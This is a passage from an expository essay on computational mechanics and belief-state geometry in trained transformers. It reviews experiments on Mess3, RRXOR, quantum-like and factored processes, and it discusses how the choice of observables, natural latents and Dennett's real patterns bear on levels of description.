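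However, Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol, because each belief state gives different next-symbol probabilities and the relation is linear. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the settings in two later studies, the probability that the next symbol is a equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1. A network with accurate next-symbol probabilities therefore already encodes the belief state in another form. The linear fit is still informative, because the output stage reads logarithms of probabilities from the residual stream, and these need not form the same shape as the probabilities themselves.

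The second process, RRXOR, separates the two kinds of information. It is the process of two random bits followed by their exclusive-or that Still and colleagues used. Someone who knows where each triple begins needs five states:

| Symbols so far in the triple | Next symbol | Next two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 or 1, equally likely | any pair, equally likely |
| 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 00 or 11 |
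| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 01 or 10 |
| 00 or 11 | 0 | 00 or 01 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 10 or 11 |

The first three of the five causal states give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the next two symbols. A network that sees only a short stretch of the record must also infer where the triples begin, which adds 31 states of partial uncertainty, for a total of 36 belief states.

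Shai and colleagues could not decode the 36 states well from any single layer, including the final one, but succeeded when they joined the activations of all the layers into one list. The distances between the decoded points matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched differences in next-symbol probabilities much less closely, with an R² of 0.31.

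The 0.95 is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose the map to reproduce the beliefs. But no linear map could have reproduced them from activations that contained only next-symbol forecasts. It makes sense that the final layer lacks the full belief state, because it only has to predict the next symbol at that position. A fit to all layers together uses several times as many activations, so it is more likely to match by chance. However, the fit improved as the network's predictions improved during training.

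A transformer can also predict RRXOR perfectly without this geometry. Shai and colleagues cite a network whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which does so without representing belief states linearly. So optimal prediction does not require a linear representation, and a failed linear fit does not prove that the information is absent. Ordinary training did produce a linear representation, but this is an empirical finding about training that the theory of causal states alone does not imply.

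Longer training brings the representation closer to the true beliefs, up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as in the founding experiment. The errors of the linear fit and the predictions both fell steadily, roughly as a power of the number of steps. One network continued to 100 million steps. Its fit improved for about the first 30 million, later worsened, and then seemed to level off.

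A finite transformer cannot express the exact Bayesian beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may instead be approaching a nearby representation that its architecture can realise exactly. A simple mathematical model of this explanation gives a curve of the right shape but does not fit the numbers. If the explanation is correct, the belief states found by linear decoding will always be an approximation to what the network computes.

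### Quantum-like and factored coordinates

A process can have infinitely many causal states that differ in only a few independent ways. A network then needs coordinates for these states, and several sets may be available. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested processes for which the most compact coordinates do not come from a classical hidden Markov model.

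The Bloch Walk process has four symbols. No finite classical hidden Markov model can generate it, but a quantum system with one qubit can. A point in a disc represents the observer's knowledge of the qubit, so two coordinates are enough to predict the process exactly. The Moon process has no finite classical or quantum generator, but it has a three-dimensional "post-quantum" model. Models of this more general kind keep the linear update rule but relax the rules for what counts as a state.

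Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on these processes and on Mess3, and fitted linear maps from the activations of all layers. To see whether the maps preserved the geometry, they compared the angles between belief states before and after decoding. As a rival, they used the beliefs of a classical model that remembers only the last three symbols:

| Process | Compact exact generator | R² with its beliefs | R² with the three-symbol model |
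|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three classical states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.5–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Three post-quantum dimensions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights gave much worse fits, so the geometry came from training. Transformers and recurrent networks also learned nearly the same geometry.

"Quantum" here refers to the arithmetic; the networks run on ordinary computers, and the process is an ordinary sequence of symbols. The Bloch Walk still has infinitely many causal states, and the qubit description locates each one with two coordinates. The three-symbol model is also a weak comparison. After three symbols, its states are either identical or completely distinct, so they cannot match a continuous disc. With the researchers' settings, the Bloch Walk's next-symbol probabilities also depend linearly on the two coordinates. The probability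 of the symbol 0, for example, is 0.25 plus 0.069 times the vertical coordinate. A good next-symbol forecast therefore already contains the belief state, as it does with Mess3.

There is another choice of coordinates when a process consists of several independent parts. Suppose one hidden bit is 1 with probability p and another, independent bit is 1 with probability q. An observer can store p and q, or the probabilities of all four combinations, which have three degrees of freedom because they sum to 1. Both records contain the same information, but for n independent bits the first has n degrees of freedom and the second has 2^n − 1.

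In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks into one sequence. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal the individual outputs. Tracking all combinations jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The network represented the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main network had only 120 dimensions, but networks with 480, more than enough for the joint representation, behaved the same way.

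The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which made separate tracking inexact. An observer cannot tell whether a given token is genuine, and this doubt applies to all five parts at once. The observer's beliefs about the parts therefore become correlated, and tracking each part separately loses this correlation. Whatever the noise level, the networks settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten at low noise, but at high noise they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information.

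For independent parts, the joint and factored coordinates identify the same causal states, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine which coordinates a network uses. With noisy tokens, the factored coordinates merge pasts that have different futures, so a network that keeps only those coordinates is not a sufficient predictor, although it may be a good approximate one. In these experiments too, each part's belief state corresponded one to one with its next-symbol forecast, so the results are better evidence of how the network arranges information than of how far ahead it predicts.

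### Whether the network uses the states

Information can be present in the residual stream without affecting the forecast. Shai and colleagues showed that belief states are present, but acknowledge that they did not test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updating. Testing this requires tracing or changing the calculation.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, traced belief updating in a one-layer transformer. Bayesian updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention instead combines all the earlier positions at once, as a weighted sum. The researchers proposed that attention computes the correction to the belief that each past symbol would justify on its own, then adds up the corrections.

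In Mess3, a symbol n steps back justifies a correction (1 − 3x)ⁿ times as large as the same symbol would now, because the hidden state may have changed since. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55 per step. The sum of separate corrections then compares with the exact belief as follows:

| Symbols seen | State 1, by adding corrections | State 1, exact |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| aa | 0.747 | 0.735 |
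| aaa | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| long run of a | 0.926 | 0.818 |

Adding corrections exaggerates repeated evidence because it doesn't account for what was already inferred from the earlier symbols. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the sum after two a's would be 1.29, which is too large to be a probability.

The trained network largely matched the proposal. Attention weights on earlier positions shrank by a factor of about (1 − 3x) per step, almost regardless of the symbols there. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal, and the MLP then bent it into nearly the correct shape. Piotrowski and colleagues found the best match after attention for α between 0.2 and 0.6. They do not fully explain what the MLP does.

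The proposal also predicted that a network with a single attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) would fail when x is above 1/3. In that range 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol counts against its own state one step later, but attention weights cannot be negative. The single-head network formed an incomplete belief geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, the network could add evidence through one and subtract it through the other, and the full geometry appeared. This ties the geometry to performance more closely than decoding does, although adding a head changes more than the belief state.

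Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, changed the belief directly. Their sequences consist of triples in random order, each containing a hidden cause and its two effects. Every variable is either + or −, and each effect matches the cause with probability p. The symbols come from one of three contexts, which have separate alphabets and values of p of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When the effects come first, the network must infer the cause from them. For p = 0.8 the correct inferences are:

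| Effects seen | Log-odds that the cause is + | Probability that the cause is + |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| + | 1.39 | 0.8 |
| + and + | 2.77 | 0.941 |
| + and − | 0 | 0.5 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and each effect raises or lowers them by the same amount. The researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. After attention, one direction in the residual stream encoded the sign of the evidence, but had the same value for one + as for two. The amount of evidence instead affected the length of the activation vector. The last stage before the output rescales this vector to a standard length, which boosted the signal when two effects agreed.

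Mohammadpour and Franke then added fixed amounts to the activations along the evidence direction. If the network uses this direction as a belief about the cause, two forecasts should change together: the one for the cause and the one for the effect that has not yet appeared. Bayes's rule gives

2P(effect is +) − 1 = (2p − 1) · (2P(cause is +) − 1).

For example, with p = 0.8, raising the probability of the cause from 0.8 to 0.941 should raise the probability of the unseen effect from 0.68 to about 0.765. The two forecasts changed together roughly as the rule requires, most accurately in the context where cause and effect were most strongly linked. This is the best evidence here that a network uses a decoded belief, because the researchers changed the belief and saw the expected changes in the forecasts.

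They also trained each network with one context in which it never had to predict the cause after seeing both effects. In that context, the network still combined the evidence in the right direction, but two agreeing effects produced less than double the log-odds of one, so the mechanism carried over imperfectly. The task is also very simple. Nothing in one triple affects the next, so the network never has to carry a belief past three symbols.

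### Whether the network holds only the minimal predictor

A minimal predictor discards every difference between pasts that give the same distribution over futures. A linear fit to the residual stream cannot show that a transformer does this, because the fit leaves out any information it doesn't use. The Mess3 fractal lay in a plane, and the other 62 dimensions of the residual stream could have contained any amount of further detail about the past.

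Transformers also keep the activations of all earlier positions in the context for attention to read, so the network as a whole stores far more than the present causal state. Teoh and colleagues argue that this removes the pressure to compress. They report that their extra training objective gives more compact representations, but their theorem proves only that the final state is sufficient. A network whose final state recorded the entire past would satisfy both of the theorem's conditions.

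The factored experiment comes closest to measuring economy, since 11 dimensions account for 95% of the variation and the theory predicted ten. But the remaining 5% may contain details about the past, because small variations can carry a lot of information. The number of dimensions also differs from Cμ, since Mess3 has uncountably many belief states that all fit in a plane.

The activations in the cause-and-effect networks are not minimal. Once the cause and one effect have appeared, the value of that effect no longer helps predict the other effect, so two pasts that differ only in this value belong to the same causal state. The networks' forecasts were the same for both pasts, within their ordinary error. However, Mohammadpour and Franke found that each of the two symbols contributes to the residual stream almost independently of the other. This implies that the irrelevant value is still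 present just after attention, and that later stages discard it or cancel its effect.

The experiments above show that small transformers contain good approximations to sufficient predictors, but they don't establish minimality. A direct test of minimality would take pairs of pasts from the same causal state and try to tell them apart from the activations, which would be impossible in a minimal predictor. The uniqueness theorem covers only predictors that are both sufficient and minimal, so it doesn't imply that two well-trained networks must have the same internal states. The similarity Riechers and colleagues found between architectures is an experimental result about the part of the activations their linear maps picked out.

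### Networks trained on ordinary text

Nobody can write down a hidden Markov model of English, so we don't have the correct belief states for ordinary text to compare with the activations. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states of natural language to have more dimensions than a residual stream. If so, a network could hold only a compressed version of them.

Some findings are consistent with language models forming predictive states. Shai and colleagues cite the "Future Lens" study, which found that single internal states of a model trained on natural text contain information about several future tokens. In an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, a language model read a series of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Its activations tracked the curve's mean and variance and adapted when these changed. The experimenters knew the correct values because they had supplied the numbers, so the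 result applies to an artificial series and not to the text the model learned from.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring. At each token it kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents and compared it with an ideal observer who knew the ring and exactly how each value influenced the text.

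A linear fit decoded the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The fit's most probable value was correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. But a second network, trained on documents in which the variable jumped to any other value with equal probability, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the decodable information therefore came from recognising the style of recent words, and knowledge of the ring added relatively little. Knowledge of the ring doesn't help before the variable first changes, and the two networks did equally well on that part of each document.

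The average activations for the eight values gave better evidence of the ring. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 possible orders of the values around a circle, and the true order fitted best, but that order did not stand out in the control networks. The first network had evidently learned which values were neighbours, although the documents never labelled them. The experiment shows that decoding can work when the hidden variable only slightly influences complicated text. It does not test whether the network uses the beliefs, and the text came from a steered language model, not people.

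Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on natural text with no hidden-state structure planted in it. A *sparse autoencoder* split one layer's activations into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and found thirteen groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would.

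A triangle can also appear when separate features cover different parts of a space. To rule this out, Levinson tested whether a point's position in the triangle or tetrahedron predicted the next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed near the corners, in the interior, or both. Three control groups of randomly chosen features all failed. But the controls were mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 features, compared with 4 to 26 in the real groups. A larger group has more single features that might predict better than position, which makes the test harder for the controls to pass.

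Levinson also pushed the activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description. One group that had passed the prediction test scored 0.419, the highest score, while the controls scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Its corners seem to correspond to writing in the third, first and second person. But the second-person corner did not match its description reliably even without intervention. And the group had passed the prediction test only near the corners, whereas a belief state should be most useful in the interior, where it represents a mixture of possibilities.

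Levinson calls the results preliminary and notes that related surface features of the text could explain them. The results make it plausible that a large model contains structures like belief states, but provide only weak evidence that it uses them. Because the process that generates the text is unknown, nobody can check whether a triangle in Gemma represents correct probabilities, let alone whether it belongs to a minimal predictor.

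### What the experimenter chooses

The tokens are the observables here, and the experimenter chooses them before training. RRXOR has five causal states and a Cμ of about 2.25 bits when each bit is a token. If each complete triple of the same bits were a token, the record would be a series of independent draws from 000, 011, 101 and 110, with one causal state and a Cμ of zero. A transformer trained on the triples could predict as well as possible without keeping any information about earlier ones.

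The experimenter also chooses the target of the linear fit. If a linear map recovers one set of quantities, a different linear map recovers any linear function of them. In Mess3, fitting the next-symbol probabilities would therefore work exactly as well as fitting the beliefs. The triangle's corners stand for hidden states because the generator had three hidden states, and the fit cannot show that the network distinguishes those corners from other points in the plane.

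The target is only partly arbitrary. Riechers and colleagues point out that the process alone determines the geometry of the smallest linear model, up to a linear transformation, so all such models give the same fit. But fits to nonlinear functions of the beliefs can differ. Mohammadpour and Franke worked with log-odds, and two coordinates that reproduce a set of probabilities exactly will generally not reproduce their log-odds.

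A good fit at one level of detail also guarantees a good fit at some coarser levels. In RRXOR, adding the probabilities of the last two causal states in the table gives the probability that two symbols of the triple have already appeared. A linear map that decodes the full belief state therefore also yields a coarser description that records only the position within the triple. Since both descriptions can be decoded from the same activations, decoding gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

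## Whether uniqueness settles the level of description

Where decoding cannot choose between levels of description, the uniqueness theorem looks more promising, because it allows only one smallest exact predictor. But it does not select a level either, for reasons that fit in four lines:

1. For a given process, there is exactly one smallest exact predictor, apart from the names of its states and pasts of probability zero.
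2. A physical system yields a process only after somebody decides what to record and how often.
3. Different decisions generally yield different ε-machines, and the theorem does not rank them.
4. Therefore exact prediction with the least memory does not, by itself, select a level of description.

The first line is the theorem, and the clock-and-coin device illustrates the next two, since its 15 possible records include several with different ε-machines. The third line still holds if we apply the theorem's own rule (first predict as well as possible, then use as little memory as possible) to all the records at once. An instrument that always gives the same reading leaves no uncertainty and needs no memory, so this rule would choose it for every system. Ranking records therefore requires deciding what is worth predicting.

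Shalizi and Moore accept the conclusion. They imagine men in black who bring them a beaker of shiny black goo and ask what will make it quiver. Their instruments and the visitors' interests determine what they measure first, but the physics of the goo determines whether they need another variable or can drop one. In this sense, "Nature has no preferred questions". Their position lies between treating macroscopic states as purely objective and treating entropy as only a measure of somebody's ignorance. The first view would require physicists to use a single level of description, yet thermodynamics and fluid dynamics both work. The second would imply that an ice cube melts when a person becomes ignorant enough about it, which Shalizi and Moore call absurd.

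Shalizi and Crutchfield want "to let the process describe itself, on its own terms", without prior assumptions about its structure. They quote Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, which divides animals into those that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, those that have just broken a vase, and so on. They object that we learn nothing about animals from such a scheme.

Computational mechanics could only partly improve on the encyclopedia. If a zookeeper recorded each day's arrivals in its categories, the causal states would merge any categories that had the same implications for later entries. The history of entries might also reveal distinctions that the categories lack, as it reveals odd and even counts in the even process. But the zookeeper would still be predicting the next entry in the Emperor's scheme. A process, as Shalizi and Crutchfield define it, already has an alphabet, so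 any description it yields is in symbols that somebody has chosen. Their ambition to let a process describe itself is therefore compatible with the later paper, but more limited than it sounds.

### Candidates for privileged observables

The choice of alphabet would matter less if one set of observables were privileged. The finest physical description is an obvious candidate, because every coarser record is a function of it, but it is only one level of description and often not a useful one. At that level, according to Shalizi and Moore, each microstate is its own causal state, almost by definition. To illustrate the limits of such a description, they point to cellular automata, grid models such as the Game of Life. A researcher can know the exact state of the grid and the exact rule and still find it very hard to say what the grid will do or why. Researchers make progress by discarding most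 of the detail.

The finest description also requires choices. Positions and velocities are continuous, so an observer needs a grid to turn them into symbols. The atoms in Wallace's box of chlorine are also not the bottom level of physics.

Baltieri and colleagues show that fixing an agent's sensors and actions still leaves three canonical models, one each for the environment, the agent and the two together. A robot's camera and motors determine what it can see and do, whatever an outside scientist finds interesting, but they don't determine which of these systems to model. A state that is sufficient for predicting the robot's observations, given its actions, may not be sufficient for predicting its next action. Anyone who finds a predictive state inside a trained network therefore has to ask which of the three systems it describes.

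This approach also needs a boundary around the agent, because a person's sensory input could be either the light that reaches the eye or the nerve signals that leave it, and these are different records. A gas has no sensors, so it has no sensory input to use as the record.

Closure usually leaves several levels, as the three-state chain and the Ehrenfest gas showed. But once a quantity of interest is named, a finite Markov chain has exactly one coarsest level that passes Kemeny and Snell's test and determines that quantity. For any two levels that do both, the finest closed level at least as coarse as both never merges states with different values of the quantity. That level therefore determines the quantity too, so two different levels can't both be the coarsest.

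Suppose someone wants to know which chamber of the 40-molecule Ehrenfest gas contains more molecules. A tie is possible at the next step if the first chamber holds 19 molecules but not if it holds 18, and the gas can reach 19 in one step from 18 but not from 17. Continuing this way separates all 41 counts, so the coarsest closed level is the exact number of molecules in the first chamber. If the question is only whether that number is odd or even, the coarsest closed level has two states. Shalizi and Moore's method of refining physical readings likewise gives a unique result for each starting point, but someone still has to choose the starting point.

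Ranking records by efficiency doesn't remove the choice of what to observe, because the ranking depends on the time step and a record can rank higher by omitting whatever is hard to predict.

### Variables that different observers would share

A more recent approach looks for variables that do not depend on any one observer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂. They may explain the connection between these quantities with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. They use two conditions:

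- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent for someone who knows the latent. Both observers' latents must satisfy this.
- *Redundancy* means that X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Results that always agree can be independent only if they have just one possible value, so Alice's latent has only one possible value given Bob's.

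Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. It follows that any two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ are the same up to renaming. This uniqueness theorem is stated without reference to memory.

The two uniqueness theorems can be compared when X₁ is the past of a process and X₂ is its future. The causal state satisfies mediation, meaning that the past and future are independent given the causal state, and the past determines it. It is therefore a natural latent exactly when the future also determines it, that is, when the process has zero crypticity. The even process meets this condition, so the hidden state of any generator of the process must determine the causal state.

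The golden mean process has no exact natural latent between past and future. Such a latent would be a sufficient predictor, so it would determine the causal state. The future would determine the latent, and therefore the causal state, but in this process the future does not determine the causal state. Two observers who explain the same golden mean record with different generators are not guaranteed to share the causal state, even though the ε-machine is unique.

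Wentworth and Lorell's physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. Their theorem allows for such approximations. In one calculation, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side is in the majority, and repeats the experiment. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

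This is the best of the candidates, because it explains why observers with different models might share a concept. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree about the observables and about some way to divide them into parts. The clock-and-coin device shows how much depends on the division:

| X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Past of the whole device | Future of the whole device | The clock |
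| Coin bit now | Both bits now | The coin |
| Clock bit now | Coin bit now | Nothing (a constant) |

The chunks of gas must not be too close together, because neighbouring chunks share more than their temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also note that many distributions have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

They cite evidence that minds converge in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. But networks trained on human text and photographs inherit the human choice of what to observe, so their agreement with people is weak evidence about observers with different senses or of a very different size.

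### Variable choice and real patterns

Philosophers of causation have a similar problem. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, notes that researchers who describe a system with different variables often reach different conclusions about what causes what. He holds that some choices are better than others, and defends criteria based on *interventionism*, which explains causation in terms of what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. One criterion favours variables that people can manipulate independently. Interventions can distinguish between variables that predict equally well, such as air pressure and the position of a barometer needle.

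Even so, several sets of variables may remain. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that neither is the correct one. Suppose that the temperature in a shed equals the outdoor temperature plus whatever a heater adds, and that the heater's setting has nothing to do with the weather. We can describe this system with outdoor and indoor temperature, where the first causes the second, or with outdoor temperature and the difference between the two, which are unrelated. Either description can be translated into the other. Eberhardt explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help us choose between such sets. An experimenter who controls the heater's dial has a good reason to use the difference,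 but this reason depends partly on the equipment.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's 2003 version of interventionism lacks effective constraints on variables, so it either cannot justify preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours explanations that are too abstract. Closure also allows too much abstraction, because a constant record always satisfies it. *A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* instead justifies variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, a constraint it calls the "tyranny of availability". This approach is similar to what happens with the black goo, and it explicitly makes the choice of variables depend on the investigator's situation.

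A parallel debate followed Dennett's *Real Patterns*. Dennett needs criteria to distinguish patterns that reflect structures in the world from spurious ones. James Ladyman and Don Ross refined his criteria in 2007 as part of their *structural realism*, the view that structures, rather than individual things, are real. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that these criteria fail, and that if any pattern in the data is real, they all are.

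His argument begins with arithmetic. Any set of data E can be written as E = A + R, where A is any pattern of the same length and R is whatever remains after subtracting it. Since there are infinitely many choices of A, the data can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Scientists use several of these divisions at once. In a global map of sea level, oceanographers attribute the bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, and a difference of some 150 metres between the seas around Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity. Smaller differences, such as the sea being about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, come from tides, currents, winds and similar causes.

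The sea-level example is good evidence that one set of data can contain several real patterns, but it doesn't show that every choice of A is as good as these. If A is an arbitrary string, R has to cancel it digit by digit, and A doesn't help predict next year's measurements. By Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition, such an A captures no pattern, because it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the future. But their definition uses the probabilities of the process, and McAllister could reply that scientists have only the data.

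*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. A system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system's states as that pattern. Applied to observables, this test favours short observation maps and would exclude one that uses a huge table to translate the states of a stone into a game of chess.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with commands for reading the clock and the coin, recording their exclusive-or takes a longer program than recording the coin. If the language instead has commands for reading the clock and the exclusive-or, the coin takes the longer program, because the coin is the exclusive-or of those two. The test therefore cannot choose between the coin and the exclusive-or, though it can exclude absurd maps, for which the difference in program length between reasonable languages is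 small compared with the length of the table.

### What moving the question achieves

Moving the question from levels to observables is arguably progress, although someone who hoped that prediction would reveal *the* states of a system may see it as a failure. People who disagree about whether a gas is "really" molecules or a fluid can state what each of them wants to record, then calculate how much memory each record requires, how predictable it is and whether it is closed. Some apparent choices also disappear, because different readings can give the same causal states.

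The theorem also settles some disputes completely. If two forecasters with the same record both want the smallest exact predictor but arrive at different machines, at least one of them has made a mistake or has too little data. Quine's rival translators, by contrast, can disagree even when neither has made a mistake or lacks data.

The choice of observables does not make the results subjective either. Woodward argues this about causal analysis, where once researchers have specified their goal, which variables serve it depends on the system. The results can also lead researchers to revise their first choice, as when hysteresis in a ferromagnet reveals a missing variable.

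How much the theory contributes depends on the system. For a gas near equilibrium, the causal states are just the readings, so an observer who decides to record temperature and pressure has already chosen the thermodynamic level. In the even process, the theory contributes more, because the causal states contain a distinction that the observer did not put into the record.

Shalizi and Moore do not know why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, or why it plays a similar role in systems with very different microscopic physics. This would be a surprising coincidence if people's interests alone determined the level of description, so it counts against treating the choice as entirely the observer's. Natural latents offer a partial explanation, since many systems have distant parts that share a temperature, but this explanation requires the system to be divided into parts first.

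Shalizi is cautious about the philosophical question that uniqueness seemed likely to answer. When he added news of the proof to his note in The Bactra Review, he wrote that he "shan't attempt to say" where it leaves Quine and Dennett.

### Two interpreters of one person

The same issues arise when an observer describes a person in terms of goals. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who each interpret the behaviour of a woman, Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some details, because each idealises the pattern in her behaviour differently. They sometimes make different bets about what she will do, even about whether she will take her own life.

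Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because his two interpreters, Brown and Jones, make different predictions. In computational mechanics, changing the temperature scale renames the symbols without changing the causal states. But two interpreters who assign different probabilities to the same act cannot both have the exact predictor.

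They can still do equally well. Suppose that Ella sleeps well on half of all nights and receives a letter on half of all days, independently. The next day she receives an invitation, and her probability of accepting it depends on how many of these two good things happened. Brown thinks she wants to stay at home and goes out only when everything has gone well. Jones thinks she wants company and declines only when nothing has. Each uses the correct average for the days they group together:

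| | Exact predictor | Brown | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of accepting after two good things | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| After one | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| After none | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Memory (bits) | 1.5 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Uncertainty about her answer (bits) | 0.734 | 0.828 | 0.828 |

Brown and Jones disagree after exactly one good thing, which is half the time, and then bet on opposite outcomes. Yet they have the same memory and accuracy, and no other summary with only two groups predicts better. If each bets on the likelier answer, both are right 70% of the time. Someone who uses the exact predictor is also right 70% of the time, because Ella's answer on the disputed days is a coin toss. The uniqueness theorem shows that both interpreters have the wrong probability on those days. It doesn't determine which account of what she wants is right, because it doesn't cover accounts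 that, like these two, give up some accuracy in their probabilities for simplicity.

Even the exact predictor contains no desires, since its three states specify only how likely Ella is to accept. A clock or a box of gas has causal states in the same sense. A desire may also persist through many causal states, because a causal state lasts only until the next symbol changes the forecast. A chess player, for example, keeps wanting to win as the position, and therefore the forecast of the next move, changes.

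Conversely, one pattern of behaviour can fit several goals. A person who always takes the coast road may love the sea or hate the motorway. The agent model of Baltieri and colleagues helps somewhat, because it covers how the agent would respond to any sequence of observations. It could show what the person would do if a new motorway also ran along the sea. But it models only behaviour, so two goals that recommend the same action in every circumstance give the same agent model, and an agent that is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one. Baltieri and colleagues mention related methods that weight future observations by how desirable they are, but this desirability has to be added because the causal states do not supply it.

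Looking inside Ella's brain may not settle what she wants. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures. Dennett disagrees, and illustrates his view with two programs that print noisy black and white bars. One prints exact bars and then adds noise. The other scatters black dots around evenly spaced centres, then sharpens the edges by repeatedly replacing small groups of dots with the majority colour. Someone who can tell which program produced a picture may still reasonably describe it as bars. Goals and causal states can likewise summarise behaviour without identifying the mechanism.

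Describing Ella's behaviour involves a choice of observables. "Accepts an invitation" and "moves her lips" are different records of the same event. Dennett gives a reason to prefer meanings in some cases. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window affects crowds differently in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. An intervention could test this by changing the words and the colours separately. The example supports describing people's behaviour in terms of meaning, but it does not support any particular account of their goals.

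Goal descriptions also save computation, which Cμ does not measure. Someone who treats the chess computer in the Game of Life as a player mainly saves the work of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. Cμ counts only the bits that an exact forecaster must remember, however long it takes to turn them into a forecast.
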